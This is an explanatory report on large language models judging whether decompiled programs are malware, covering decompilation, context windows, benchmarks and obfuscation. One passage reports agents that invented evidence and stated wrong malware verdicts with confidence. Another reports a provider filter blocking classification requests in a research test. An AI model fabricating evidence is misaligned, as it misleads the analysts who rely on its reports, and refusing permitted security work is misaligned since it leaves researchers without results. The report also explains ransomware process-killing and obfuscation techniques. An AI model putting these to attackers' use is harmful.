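# Using large language models to judge whether code is malware: context limits, token cost and the reliability of verdicts on decompiled programs

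## Malware verdicts and how a language model reads a program

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers it runs on, or acts against them without their consent. Security teams must separate it from the far larger number of ordinary programs, usually without the source code, the text that a programmer wrote, because attackers distribute only the compiled program. Some teams now turn the compiled program back into approximate, readable code and ask a large language model whether the program is malicious. A large language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its verdict is malicious, benign or, where the system allows it, undecided.

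The volume of files explains the interest in automating this work. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) reported that new malware files were blocked about 4.7 million times a day between July 2025 and June 2026.

### What counts as malware

Microsoft's public criteria describe malware as code that "compromises user security". They list backdoors, which give an attacker remote control of a device, password stealers, ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, and about a dozen other kinds. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, gave the language models they tested a fuller definition, in which malicious code intentionally performs harmful, covert or unauthorised actions without the users' knowledge or consent. The instructions in a program file specify operations for the processor and do not record intent or consent.

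Malware and benign programs can perform the same operations. A backup program encrypts files, as ransomware does, and a web server waits for incoming connections, as a backdoor does. Efe and Raina included an encryption routine, a web client, a network server and a tool that lists running processes among their fifty benign test programs, so that a model could not find the malware by looking for network code or encryption.

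Several grey classes lie between malware and ordinary software, and each vendor sets their borders by policy. Microsoft's criteria define "unwanted software", which might hide the fact that it is running or install other programs without permission. They also define potentially unwanted applications, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages, and state that these are not malware. File-sharing clients and cryptocurrency miners count as potentially unwanted only in enterprises, so the same file is classified differently on a home computer and an office one. Another kind of potentially unwanted application, "poor industry reputation", depends on what other security vendors detect rather than on the code. The criteria also cover "tampering software", which lowers a device's defences, for example by switching off its antivirus product. Microsoft's naming scheme for detections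 makes similar distinctions, listing "HackTool" under malware and "MonitoringTool" under unwanted software.

Remote administration tools have no class of their own in those criteria, and they are the hardest case. They let support staff control a computer from a distance, which is also what a backdoor does for an attacker. *PsTools* (Russinovich, 2023), the download page for a suite of Microsoft administration tools, warns that some scanners report a "remote admin" virus in the suite. The tools contain no viruses, but viruses have used them. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes phishing campaigns that abused one commercial remote management product, MSP360, to install another, ScreenConnect, as a second way in. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that abuse of remote management tools appeared in 45% of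 the endpoint incidents that the security company Huntress recorded in the first quarter of 2026. In these cases, the file that gives the attacker control is a legitimate product, so "benign" is the correct verdict on it, but that verdict leaves the break-in undetected.

### From source code to pseudo-C

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and discards much of what human readers rely on. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists the losses. Most variable and function names disappear, along with the comments and much of the information about data types. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses, and a record's named fields may survive only as distances from a starting point in memory. Compilers also optimise code by copying small functions into the places that call them, unrolling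 loops and reordering instructions, which makes the original structure harder to recognise.

Decompilers such as Ghidra (released by the US National Security Agency), RetDec and IDA Pro turn machine code back into approximate code in the style of the C programming language, known as pseudo-C. Many different source programs could have produced the same machine code, so a decompiler cannot in general recover the original. It aims to preserve the program's behaviour and to restore structure where enough information remains. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists the typical signs of missing information: placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, labels that begin with `DAT_`, and raw memory offsets.

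The following function, invented for illustration, is in that style.

```c
void FUN_00401a30(void)
{
  HANDLE pvVar1, pvVar2;
  int iVar3;
  uint uVar4;
  PROCESSENTRY32W local_238;

  pvVar1 = CreateToolhelp32Snapshot(2, 0);
  local_238.dwSize = 0x22c;
  iVar3 = Process32FirstW(pvVar1, &local_238);
  while (iVar3 != 0) {
    for (uVar4 = 0; uVar4 < DAT_00406010; uVar4 = uVar4 + 1) {
      iVar3 = lstrcmpiW(local_238.szExeFile, (&PTR_00406020)[uVar4]);
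      if (iVar3 == 0) {
        pvVar2 = OpenProcess(1, 0, local_238.th32ProcessID);
        TerminateProcess(pvVar2, 0);
        CloseHandle(pvVar2);
      }
    }
    iVar3 = Process32NextW(pvVar1, &local_238);
  }
  CloseHandle(pvVar1);
}
```

Names that begin with `FUN_`, `DAT_` and `PTR_` are the decompiler's labels for addresses. Names such as `TerminateProcess` belong to Windows functions, and they survive because the program has to request those functions from the operating system by name. The Windows names make the logic easy to follow. The function takes a snapshot of all running processes, compares each one's name with every entry in a list stored at address 00406020, and ends each process whose name matches.

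These lines don't show whether the program is malicious. The most useful missing fact is what the list contains. If it holds the names of the program's own components, the function probably belongs to an updater that closes the old version before replacing it. If the user types the name on a command line, the program resembles PsKill, the tool in Russinovich's suite that ends processes by name or number. Names of database, backup and antivirus products suggest malware. The entry *Service Stop* (2019) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, explains that a running database may not let other programs modify its files, so ransomware stops the database first. WannaCry tries to end the processes of Microsoft's mail and database servers for this reason, and Clop ends backup and security software.

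Other evidence lies elsewhere in the program. If the code that calls this function goes on to encrypt every document on the disk and leave a payment demand, the program is almost certainly malware. If nothing calls it, it may be left over from a shared library. Concealment is also evidence. The Embargo ransomware used a helper program that stored its list of security products in encrypted form, which an updater would hardly need to do. Some evidence is outside the code, such as who signed the file and how it reached the computer. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reproduces an analysis of a real file with a very similar function. A neighbouring function in that file supplied the names, including `avp.exe` and `360Tray.exe`, which belong to security products, and that list was decisive in the verdict.

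### Files that automated tools leave undecided

Security products judge most files without using pseudo-C. The oldest method is the signature, a short sequence of bytes that occurs only in one known piece of malware. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) observes that signatures take human effort, are easy to evade and do little against new malware. Trained classifiers instead learn from large collections of labelled files which statistical features, such as the imported functions or the distribution of byte values, tend to accompany malware. But attackers keep changing their programs, and some test early versions against public scanners until none detects them. Classifiers therefore lose accuracy over time after training, which researchers call concept drift.

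Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) measured in *EMBER2024* how much harder evasive files are to detect. They trained a standard classifier on 2.6 million files and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks, where it caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign files. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that at first went undetected by every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans each upload with about seventy such products. On ordinary test files, a classifier of this kind scored a random malicious file higher than a random benign one 99.69% of the time. When the malicious files were the evasive ones, this fell to 95.42%, which means wrong orderings became about fifteen times as common.

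An analyst can examine a file further in two ways. Static analysis, which includes reading pseudo-C, inspects the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs it in a sandbox, an isolated system that logs the processes it starts and the files and settings it changes. Saul and colleagues argue that attackers can alter a program's appearance far more easily than its behaviour, which favours dynamic analysis. But malware can behave harmlessly during a short run or when it detects the sandbox. Static analysis is weaker on packed files, in which a small outer program carries the real one in compressed or encrypted form. *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a static detector, had a detection rate about five percentage points lower for packed files than for unpacked ones. Static analysis also misses code that a program downloads only once it is running. *One Space, Two Views* (2026), on Android malware, gives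 these opposite weaknesses as the main reason to combine static and dynamic analysis.

People analyze the remaining files. When Microsoft tested Project Ire, an AI system that does this analysis itself, it had nearly 4,000 files that none of its automated systems could classify and that were waiting for expert reverse engineers. The work is slow and skilled, so a language model that could do part of it would ease the shortage of analysts.

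### Tokens, context windows and agents

A language model judges a program by reading its code as text, without running it. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model processes and that providers bill for. A token covers roughly four characters of English and often fewer in decompiled code, where a label such as `DAT_00406010` breaks into several tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its verdict is the text it generates this way after a prompt made up of instructions and pseudo-C. The model can connect `TerminateProcess` with ransomware because its training text included code, documentation and published analyses of malware. Token selection usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Efe and Raina ran every test five times and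 reported the spread.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the code and the model's own reasoning. In Efe and Raina's collection, Ghidra's output for the median malicious sample was 12,705 bytes long, or at least 3,200 tokens at four characters each. The longest was about 280,000 bytes, or some 70,000 tokens, and these samples were single compiled modules rather than complete programs. Text outside the window has no influence on the verdict. If a system truncated the pseudo-C and lost the list of process names, the model would have to judge the function above without the most important evidence.

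In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the code in one prompt and returns a single-pass verdict. An agent works in steps. The model writes a request, for instance to decompile one function; the surrounding software runs the right tool and appends the result to the context; and the model then makes another request or gives its verdict. An agent could look up the list at address 00406020 when the analysis turns out to need it. This approach uses more tokens, and the agent may still examine the wrong part of the program.

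### Counting errors

A test of any such system compares its verdicts with trusted labels. Saul and colleagues asked the preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs from their sandbox reports. These reports log a program's behaviour rather than show its decompiled code, but verdicts are scored the same way for both kinds of input.

| Files | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: benign | No verdict | Total |
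|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 481 | 16 | 3 | 500 |
| Benign | 44 | 456 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 525 | 472 | 3 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags, here 481 of 500, or 96.2%. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags, here 44 of 500, or 8.8%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 481 of 525, or 91.6%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 93.9% here. The base rate is the share of malicious files among all the files examined. The researchers set it at 50% for this test, and precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, falls when malware is rarer. Saul and colleagues judged a false positive rate of 8.8% too high for practical use because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones in real feeds.

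The provider's content filter blocked the requests for the three files without a verdict. Counting these files as malicious raises recall to 96.8%, so a published figure depends partly on how the testers treat such refusals. Efe and Raina's prompt allowed only the answers 0 and 1, so a model that could not tell had to guess. A verdict without a score also cannot be adjusted the way a trained classifier's output can. The classifier gives each file a score, and its operator can raise the score required for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more malware.

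### A judgement without a computable validator

Microsoft, describing Project Ire, points out that malware classification "lacks a computable validator", meaning that no procedure can take a file and a verdict and determine whether the verdict is correct. A machine can check the results of many other tasks given to AI systems. For example, running a program on a given input can show whether a reported memory error makes it crash, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line. For malware, the final authority is expert review, but experts disagree, and Microsoft adds that there is no easy way to standardise how different people classify threats.

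Running a file sometimes nearly settles whether it is malware, as when it encrypts a test machine and displays a ransom note. But a log of the run shows what the program did, not whether the user consented to it. A run in which nothing suspicious happens does not establish that the file is benign, because the program may be waiting for a date or for a command from its author. Many behaviours are also ambiguous. Microsoft gives the example of protection against reverse engineering, which malware authors use to slow analysts down and commercial software vendors use to guard their intellectual property.

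The labels in large test collections are therefore a convention. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it, and benign if none did when it was rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. This rule is sensible, but it discards the disputed files in between, which are the ones an analyst would most want help with. It also depends on waiting, because all 6,315 evasive files would have looked clean on the day they arrived.

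The lack of a validator also limits brute force. A system that hunts for memory errors can make thousands of bad guesses with little harm because the crash test discards them, but there is no comparable test for sorting thousands of malware verdicts. Narrower claims can be checked. A tool can confirm whether a particular function calls `TerminateProcess`, or measure how often a supposedly suspicious behaviour occurs in ordinary software. Saul and colleagues used the second kind of check on a benign program that Gemini had called malware, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The program was validly signed, and no antivirus product detected it. They had the model turn its suspicion about the proxy settings into a detection rule, which flagged 158 of 7,006 benign files.

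## Turning a compiled program into text a model can judge

A language model can judge a program only from the text it is given, so a team must choose whether to supply raw bytes, disassembly, pseudo-C or, in rare cases, source code. The result also depends on the tools, which handle some programming languages much better than others, and on the attacker, who can prepare a file so that the tools extract little from it.

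### Four forms of one program

Raw bytes are the contents of the file, usually printed as pairs of hexadecimal digits. They hold everything the processor needs, but a model has to decode the instructions before it can interpret them. A disassembler does this decoding and prints each machine instruction as a line of assembly language, with a short name for the operation and the addresses or registers (storage slots inside the processor) that it uses. Disassembly loses little information, but the text is long, and loops and conditions still appear as jumps between addresses. Pseudo-C restores loops, conditions and function calls, partly by guesswork. Source code adds the programmer's own names, types and comments.

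*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) shows the same fragment of an example backdoor in three of these forms. The code looks for item number 224 in a network message, copies the item's contents and passes them to the operating system as a command.

| Step | Raw bytes | Disassembly | Ghidra's pseudo-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose item 224 | `ba e0 00 00 00` | `mov edx, 0xe0` | `0xe0`, inside the next call |
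| Search the message | `e8 b6 c6 ff ff` | `call 30550` | `lVar18 = FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1)` |
| Go on only if it is there | `48 85 c0 74 6e` | `test rax, rax` and `je 33f10` | `if (lVar18 != 0)` |
| Run the contents | `e8 b7 4c fd ff` | `call system@plt` | `system((char *)&local_148)` |

The number 224 is `e0` in hexadecimal, so it appears in every column. The bytes in the last row do not include the name `system`, the standard C function for running a command. They contain only a distance to jump, and the disassembler found the name elsewhere in the file. The pseudo-C puts each call's arguments on one line and shows clearly that the program runs whatever text is in `local_148`.

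The same article gives the source code of a near-identical backdoor. Its search function is named `option_find`, and copying the item takes one line, which the compiler turned into a loop that moves eight bytes at a time. The source shows at once that data from a network message reaches a command shell, but a reader of the pseudo-C has to open `FUN_00130550` to learn where the command comes from. The verdict depends on where it comes from, because plenty of legitimate server software runs shell commands.

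Some teams now use models to reconstruct something like source code. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer rebuilt source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor used by the espionage group Turla, working from the shipped programs and vendor documentation. Rebuilt source is easier to read than pseudo-C, but it is one model's interpretation, and a mistake in it carries over into any verdict based on it.

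### How much the form matters

Folkertsma's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations* (2026), tested how well a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, detects malware in raw binary, assembly and source code. The model classified 242 samples, half of them malicious, three times in each form, and the most frequent label counted. It recognised malware about twice as often in source code as in binary, and it also did much better on assembly than on binary. A prompt that asked for reasoning before the verdict lowered recall slightly, but the gap remained.

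The samples came from SBAN, a public dataset that pairs each program's binary with assembly, source code, a label and a short text of evidence for the label. Language models generated part of this material. Among the entries taken from MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share malware, Folkertsma found that 36% lacked usable evidence or source code. Some contained only a placeholder asking the user to paste the code, yet still came with invented evidence. The filter for placeholders also searched for words as common as "here" and "additional", so it probably removed some real code. A language model then audited 1,000 of the remaining entries and rejected 59% of the labels, including about 98% of the malware labels. Folkertsma had to process more than 10,000 entries to collect 121 malicious samples.

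These figures are a good reason to avoid SBAN as a test of malware verdicts, but they don't show that 98% of the supposed malware was harmless. The auditing model received only source code and evidence, and its prompt described the code as a snippet of pseudo-C or an isolated function. Real malware contains many functions that look harmless on their own. The model gave the same answer in three runs for about 99% of entries, but those answers could still be wrong.

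The audit also gave source code an advantage in the main result, because it kept only malware whose source code looked malicious to a language model, apparently the same one that later did the classifying. This affects the gap between assembly and raw bytes less, so that gap is probably the sounder finding.

Stronger models depend less on the form in which they receive the program. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small reverse-engineering puzzles and scored their written explanations out of seven points. In the basic setup, the model fetched functions one at a time from IDA Pro. Putting IDA Pro's complete pseudo-C into the prompt instead raised the average score by 2.09 points on one puzzle and 0.84 on the other. A complete disassembly brought no reliable gain and took about twice as many tokens as pseudo-C.

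Most of the improvement came from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Gemma 4 31B went from 3.2 points to a perfect 7.0 on one puzzle when the prompt included Ghidra's output. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group, Doria and colleagues detected no significant benefit from adding pseudo-C to the prompt or from replacing it with the original source code. Two of these three models already scored at least 6.6 on the puzzle where the other models gained most, so they had almost no room to improve.

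In another test, removing the decompiler made little difference to agents' results. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, ran the December 2025 versions of Claude Code and Codex CLI on 24 puzzles from hacking competitions, with and without a decompiler. The outcome was the same for 20 of the 24, while removing the decompiler made one puzzle unsolvable for an agent and three solvable. In one of those three, the program computed its result through C++ error handling, and the decompiler's pseudo-C hid the register and stack contents that mattered. Claude Code failed with the decompiler but succeeded from the assembly alone.

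These results transfer only in part, because a puzzle has a definite answer that the agent can test and a malware verdict doesn't. They do suggest that pseudo-C matters most for small, cheap models, which are the ones a team can afford to run on every file. The strongest models have also improved since. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges on compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of them at the first attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

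### Two decompilers in one prompt

Ghidra and RetDec make different guesses about types, names and control flow, so they produce different texts from the same file. Earlier pipelines, such as Chawla and Prasad's, gave the model only one text. Efe and Raina asked how much the choice of decompiler changes the verdicts, and whether a model does better with both texts. They compiled 100 C programs, 50 benign and 50 malicious, with identical settings and decompiled each with both tools. All but one of the malicious programs were real malware from a public repository.

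Efe and Raina tested five low-cost models, because a team that sorts large volumes of files can't afford the biggest ones. Each model judged every program from Ghidra's output alone, from RetDec's alone and from both in one prompt. They also scored a consensus rule, which accepted the two separate verdicts when they agreed and otherwise used the joint prompt's verdict. The table gives the mean F1 over five runs, in percent. The last column compares the joint prompt with the better single decompiler.

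| Model | Ghidra | RetDec | Both | Consensus | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0 | 81.0 | 88.9 | 80.3 | +7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0 | 73.4 | 88.9 | 80.6 | +13.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8 | 61.1 | 79.5 | 73.1 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-35B-A3B | 79.5 | 66.7 | 78.0 | 75.2 | −1.5 |

Neither decompiler was better for all models. Switching decompilers changed Qwen's score by 12.8 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 10.7, more than most of the gains from using both. Precision was high throughout, and the typical error was to miss malware, so the gains came mainly from higher recall.

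Efe and Raina attribute the gain to complementary evidence, with one decompiler showing clearly what the other obscures. But the joint prompt also instructed the model to call the program malicious if either output gave convincing evidence. A model that misses malware and seldom raises false alarms will score higher under almost any instruction that makes it quicker to flag, even if it has gained no new information. The study doesn't separate the two effects. One way to do so would be to paste the same output twice under the same instruction. Another, which needs no further model calls, would be to flag every file that the model had flagged from either output alone.

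A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the prompt matters a great deal. Efe and Raina gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a prompt that listed typical signs of malware, such as keylogging and remote command execution. The model's score rose from 75.0 to 88.9 on Ghidra's output alone and from 73.4 to 90.1 on RetDec's alone. With both outputs together it scored 85.1, lower than with either one alone. Efe and Raina treat the results from this prompt as an optimistic upper limit, since the list could steer the model towards the kinds of malware in the benchmark. In another small experiment, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the original prompt, scored 90.3 on RetDec's output and 85.4 on both outputs together.

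The joint prompt is defensible because nobody knows in advance which decompiler will suit a given model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 83.7 on Ghidra's output, so a team that used Ghidra alone would have gained a little from adding RetDec.

Two families supply 26 of the benchmark's 50 malicious samples, with 13 each from Mirai, which builds networks of hijacked devices, and MyDoom, an email worm. A decompiler that happens to render Mirai's code clearly can therefore gain up to 13 samples at once. The spread over five runs reflects the model's randomness on the same files, not how the scores would change with other malware. The real samples have also been public for years, so their source code may have been in the models' training data. The compiled files kept part of their symbol table, the list of names that a fully stripped program lacks, and none of them was packed or obfuscated.

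These objections cast less doubt on the finding that results depend on the decompiler than on the finding that combining two decompilers' outputs improves them. A team considering paying for both outputs should compare them, on its own files, with a single output under an equally permissive instruction.

### Languages that decompilers handle badly

Every program in that benchmark was written in C, the language decompilers handle best. Grabowski and colleagues ran into the limits of the free tools while building BinaryAudit, a benchmark in which the best agent found 49% of the planted backdoors. They tested the tools on Caddy, a web server written in Go, whose compiled file is 50 MB. Radare2, a free analysis tool, loaded it in 6 minutes but produced poor code. Ghidra took 40 minutes and returned incorrect data. IDA Pro, the commercial product, loaded it in 5 minutes and produced correct, usable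 code.

Go programs are hard to analyze partly because the compiler packs the language's support code and all libraries into one file, and because Go stores text without the end marker that tools built for C expect. The free tools had problems with Rust, another newer language, although agents still solved some of the tasks. Grabowski and colleagues left Go out of the benchmark so that it would measure the agents rather than the tools. Its detection rates therefore do not cover malware written in Go.

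Ghidra doesn't fail on every Go program. In *Reunderstanding the Power of AI Through Reverse Engineering* (2026), a blogger recalls connecting an agent to Ghidra to analyse a Go program without its original names. The results contained minor errors but were broadly right. Each report concerns a single program, so together they support only the modest conclusion that a system should check that the decompiler produced sensible output before it requests a verdict. If the decompiler has failed, "benign" may mean only that the model had no usable code to judge.

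### Packing and obfuscation

A packed file restores its real code only when it runs. A decompiler translates the small outer program and leaves the rest as data, so the model receives accurate pseudo-C for the outer program but none for the code it needs to judge.

Obfuscation rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to follow. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes the common kinds. Control-flow flattening cuts a function into pieces and uses a central loop to select the next one, which hides their order. Bogus control flow adds branches that don't affect the result. Instruction substitution replaces simple operations with longer equivalents. The paper shows a bubble sort, a textbook method of sorting a list, as source code, as pseudo-C and after all three kinds of obfuscation. Its pair of nested loops is easy to recognise in the ordinary pseudo-C, but in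 the obfuscated version it becomes a long series of branches governed by numbers such as 1516223301.

Like other protection against reverse engineering, obfuscation alone doesn't prove bad intent. In *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026), a language model classified 72% of a sample of 2026 Android apps as obfuscated, and the most common method was simply renaming things. Language models nevertheless tend to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on malicious software packages, cites an experiment in which a script that only decoded a hidden string and printed a greeting consistently caused false alarms.

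*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) measured a similar effect with models of that year. Despite the title, its labels concern security flaws rather than malware. Böke and Torka took 40 C functions, half of them vulnerable, and obfuscated them during compilation. The models read LLVM IR, a textual form that compilers use between source code and machine code, so no decompiler was involved. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

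| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Vulnerable functions found, of 20 | Secure functions wrongly flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.0%, then 52.5% | 17, then 16 | 5, then 15 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 67.5%, then 57.5% | 15, then 16 | 8, then 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0%, then 60.0% | 14, then 18 | 8, then 14 |

In Böke and Torka's tests, obfuscation mostly pushed the models towards answering "insecure" whatever the code. All three flagged far more of the secure functions than before, and two also found more of the vulnerable ones. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation led the models to overlook vulnerable functions, but their results show this only for ChatGPT-4o, and only for one function. The tests used only forty functions, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss of accuracy amounts to two of them. The rise in false alarms is larger and appears in all three models, but the tests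 don't show how large it would be for malware verdicts on pseudo-C.

Having a model clean up obfuscated code before judging it may move the code further from its original meaning, at least with models from 2024 and 2025. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* scored how closely cleaned functions matched the originals in meaning. Pseudo-C can't be run, so the score combines a trained model's estimate of similarity with the overlap in inputs, global variables, function calls and return values. On code obfuscated by instruction substitution, the untouched pseudo-C scored 86.15%, GPT-4o's cleaned version 79.03% and OpenAI-o1's 80.11%. On code obfuscated by bogus control flow, the untouched pseudo-C scored 71.04% and both models' versions scored slightly lower.

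Heavier obfuscation lowered scores further. With all six of the obfuscation methods studied combined, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89%, ahead of two small specialised models at 58.30% and 54.62%. Cleaned code is easier to read, and on 500 functions from malware the reasoning models cut a standard measure of complexity by nearly 60%. But if cleaning removes a network call from a function, the result is worse evidence than the messy original.

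### What agents recover from protected programs

Agents can avoid the cleaning step. In the competition puzzles of Nishizaka and colleagues, agents let packed code unpack itself and then copied the result from memory. Eight of the 24 puzzles ran their logic on an invented processor for which no decompiler exists, and agents solved six of these by writing their own emulator or disassembler. Overall, 88% of the 24 puzzles were solved by at least one agent. Every agent failed on one puzzle that was hard to observe while running.

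In 2026, the security company Quarkslab tested agents on programs with increasingly strong protection, each containing secret strings to find. The agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and later Opus 5, often recovered the strings, taking about 45 minutes on average in protected code. Quarkslab never saw an agent undo a protection. The agents located the part that decoded the strings and rewrote it or ran it separately, ignoring the tangled code around it. *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, a 2026 talk at the Recon conference, similarly argues that the advance lies in models coordinating many analysis tools, and that models still don't understand obfuscated code perfectly.

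Quarkslab also found that agents can mistake legitimate protection for malware, which is a more serious problem for a system that gives verdicts. Some of the test programs contained code that checks whether someone is debugging or tampering with them. This code reads files and probes permissions in a deliberately inconspicuous way, and agents repeatedly described it as typical of spyware or of malware that takes commands from a remote server. Once an agent had settled on this explanation, it kept to it in later steps and sometimes invented evidence for it, and the wrong reports sounded as confident as the correct ones.

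Malware authors have begun to try protections aimed specifically at language models. According to CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the research group SentinelLabs found 210 files on VirusTotal that matched one such tool, released in late October 2026. At least five antivirus engines flagged 32 of them, and two were probably variants of a Brazilian banking trojan. SentinelLabs had its own agents analyse one of the two after telling them about the tool's decoys, and they recovered its core behaviour without running it.

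The group then ran the agents with and without that notice on two harmless samples published with the tool. The agents reached the same main findings either way, but without the notice they hit the limit of 4 million tokens or 80 model responses before finishing the report.

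## Fitting a program into the context window

The pseudo-C that a decompiler produces is far longer than the original program. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) ran Ghidra on Windows programs and asked several models for verdicts on the output. One sample, a copy of the ProRat backdoor, grew from 187 KB to about 2.5 MB of pseudo-C, roughly thirteen times its original size. Machine instructions are compact, often two to five bytes each, whereas a line of pseudo-C contains long labels, type conversions and indentation. Text this long may exceed the model's context window, and even if it fits, the model may overlook the few lines that matter.

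### Counting the tokens

At four characters per token, 2.5 MB is about 625,000 tokens, which leading models of late 2026 can accept. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and the remaining 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model.

Pseudo-C, however, often has fewer than four characters per token. In Google's 2024 test on WannaCry, the pseudo-C of two programs filled files of 268 KB and 231 KB and came to more than 280,000 tokens, according to Cybersecurity News' *Gemini 1.5 Pro For Malware Analysis*. That is under 1.8 characters per token. At that rate the ProRat sample would need about 1.4 million tokens, too many for either of the models above. It would fit into GPT-6 Astra's input limit only at a rate of at least 2.7 characters per token. Providers split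 text differently, so a team should run the provider's token counter on its own files instead of dividing their size by four.

Program sizes vary widely. The median malicious sample in Efe and Raina's collection came to about 3,200 tokens. The web server Caddy is a 50 MB file, and even if its pseudo-C were no longer than that, it would need 12.5 million tokens at four characters per token.

Disassembly is harder to fit into the context window than decompiled pseudo-C because it is longer. Quintero, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash*, chose pseudo-C for Google's pipeline because it was five to ten times more concise than disassembly. Doria and colleagues found that disassembly was only about twice as long as pseudo-C on small puzzles.

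Omitting the bodies of standard library functions shortens the input and loses almost no information. Compilers copy these functions into many programs, and IDA Pro can recognise them by comparing each function in a program with a collection of known signatures. A system can then print only their names. This works only for libraries in the collection, and an attacker may prevent a match by compiling a library with unusual settings.

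### Whole programs in one prompt, 2024

In 2024 Google tested whether a model could read an entire program at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of 1 million tokens, and Google Cloud reported that the other models it tried could not process malware code in a single pass. Given all of WannaCry's decompiled code, Gemini answered in 34 seconds and identified the kill switch, a web address that makes the program stop if it responds. WannaCry is among the most thoroughly documented malware, so Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of the kill switch. VirusTotal's *Analyzing Malware in Binaries and Executables with AI* (2024) responds to this objection with examples of new, previously undetected malware.

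Quintero and colleagues followed this with a larger run on the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took 1,000 Windows files at random from VirusTotal's incoming stream, unpacked and decompiled them, and sent each file's pseudo-C to the model. The model took 12.72 seconds per file on average, and just under a minute for the slowest, an obfuscated 5.91 MB backdoor. In one case it identified a keylogger that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected, and in another it recognised that a game launcher flagged by two products was harmless.

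These six examples were selected, and Quintero and colleagues gave no error rate for the 1,000 files. They reported that when unpacking failed, Gemini could describe only the packer. The run showed that a model could process a whole program quickly, which had been in doubt, but it did not show how often the verdicts were right.

### Code that does not fit and code that gets lost

*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in a pilot study for a detection system of the same name. The pilot used 250 malicious software projects, fifty each in JavaScript, Python, Go, Java and PHP, and three reviewers checked every project. The model was DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which has a context window of less than a million tokens. It read source code, so the pilot needed no decompiler.

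The model received each project in three forms. One was all the code in the repository, in a single prompt. Another contained only the files that call sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections. The smallest was a slice, the minimal code that holds the complete malicious logic.

| Input | Did not fit | Missed, of those that fit | Found, of all 250 | Tokens, as published |
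|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repositories | 63 (25.2%) | 9 of 187 | 178 | 39.7 million |
| Files with sensitive calls | 24 (9.6%) | 9 of 226 | 217 | 8.2 million |
| Slices cut by hand | 0 | 1 of 250 | 249 | 0.94 million |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues give for each language. The overall miss rates they report are slightly different, at 4.1% for repositories, 3.4% for files and 0.5% for slices. The token figures for the five languages add up to 27.1 million for repositories and 0.53 million for slices, which differ more from the published totals. Those totals may cover a larger set, since the article mentions 409 samples in its text but lists 250 in its results. With either set of totals, slices needed about 2% of the tokens that repositories did.

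Whole repositories failed mostly because they did not fit in the context window, which happened seven times as often as a miss. The published miss rates exclude these cases. Many would probably fit in a current model's context window, since the PHP projects, the largest group, averaged about 313,000 tokens. Length is a weaker explanation for the misses, since seven of the nine were JavaScript projects, which were the shortest, averaging about 1,100 lines and 30,000 tokens. With slices, the model missed only one of the fifty JavaScript projects.

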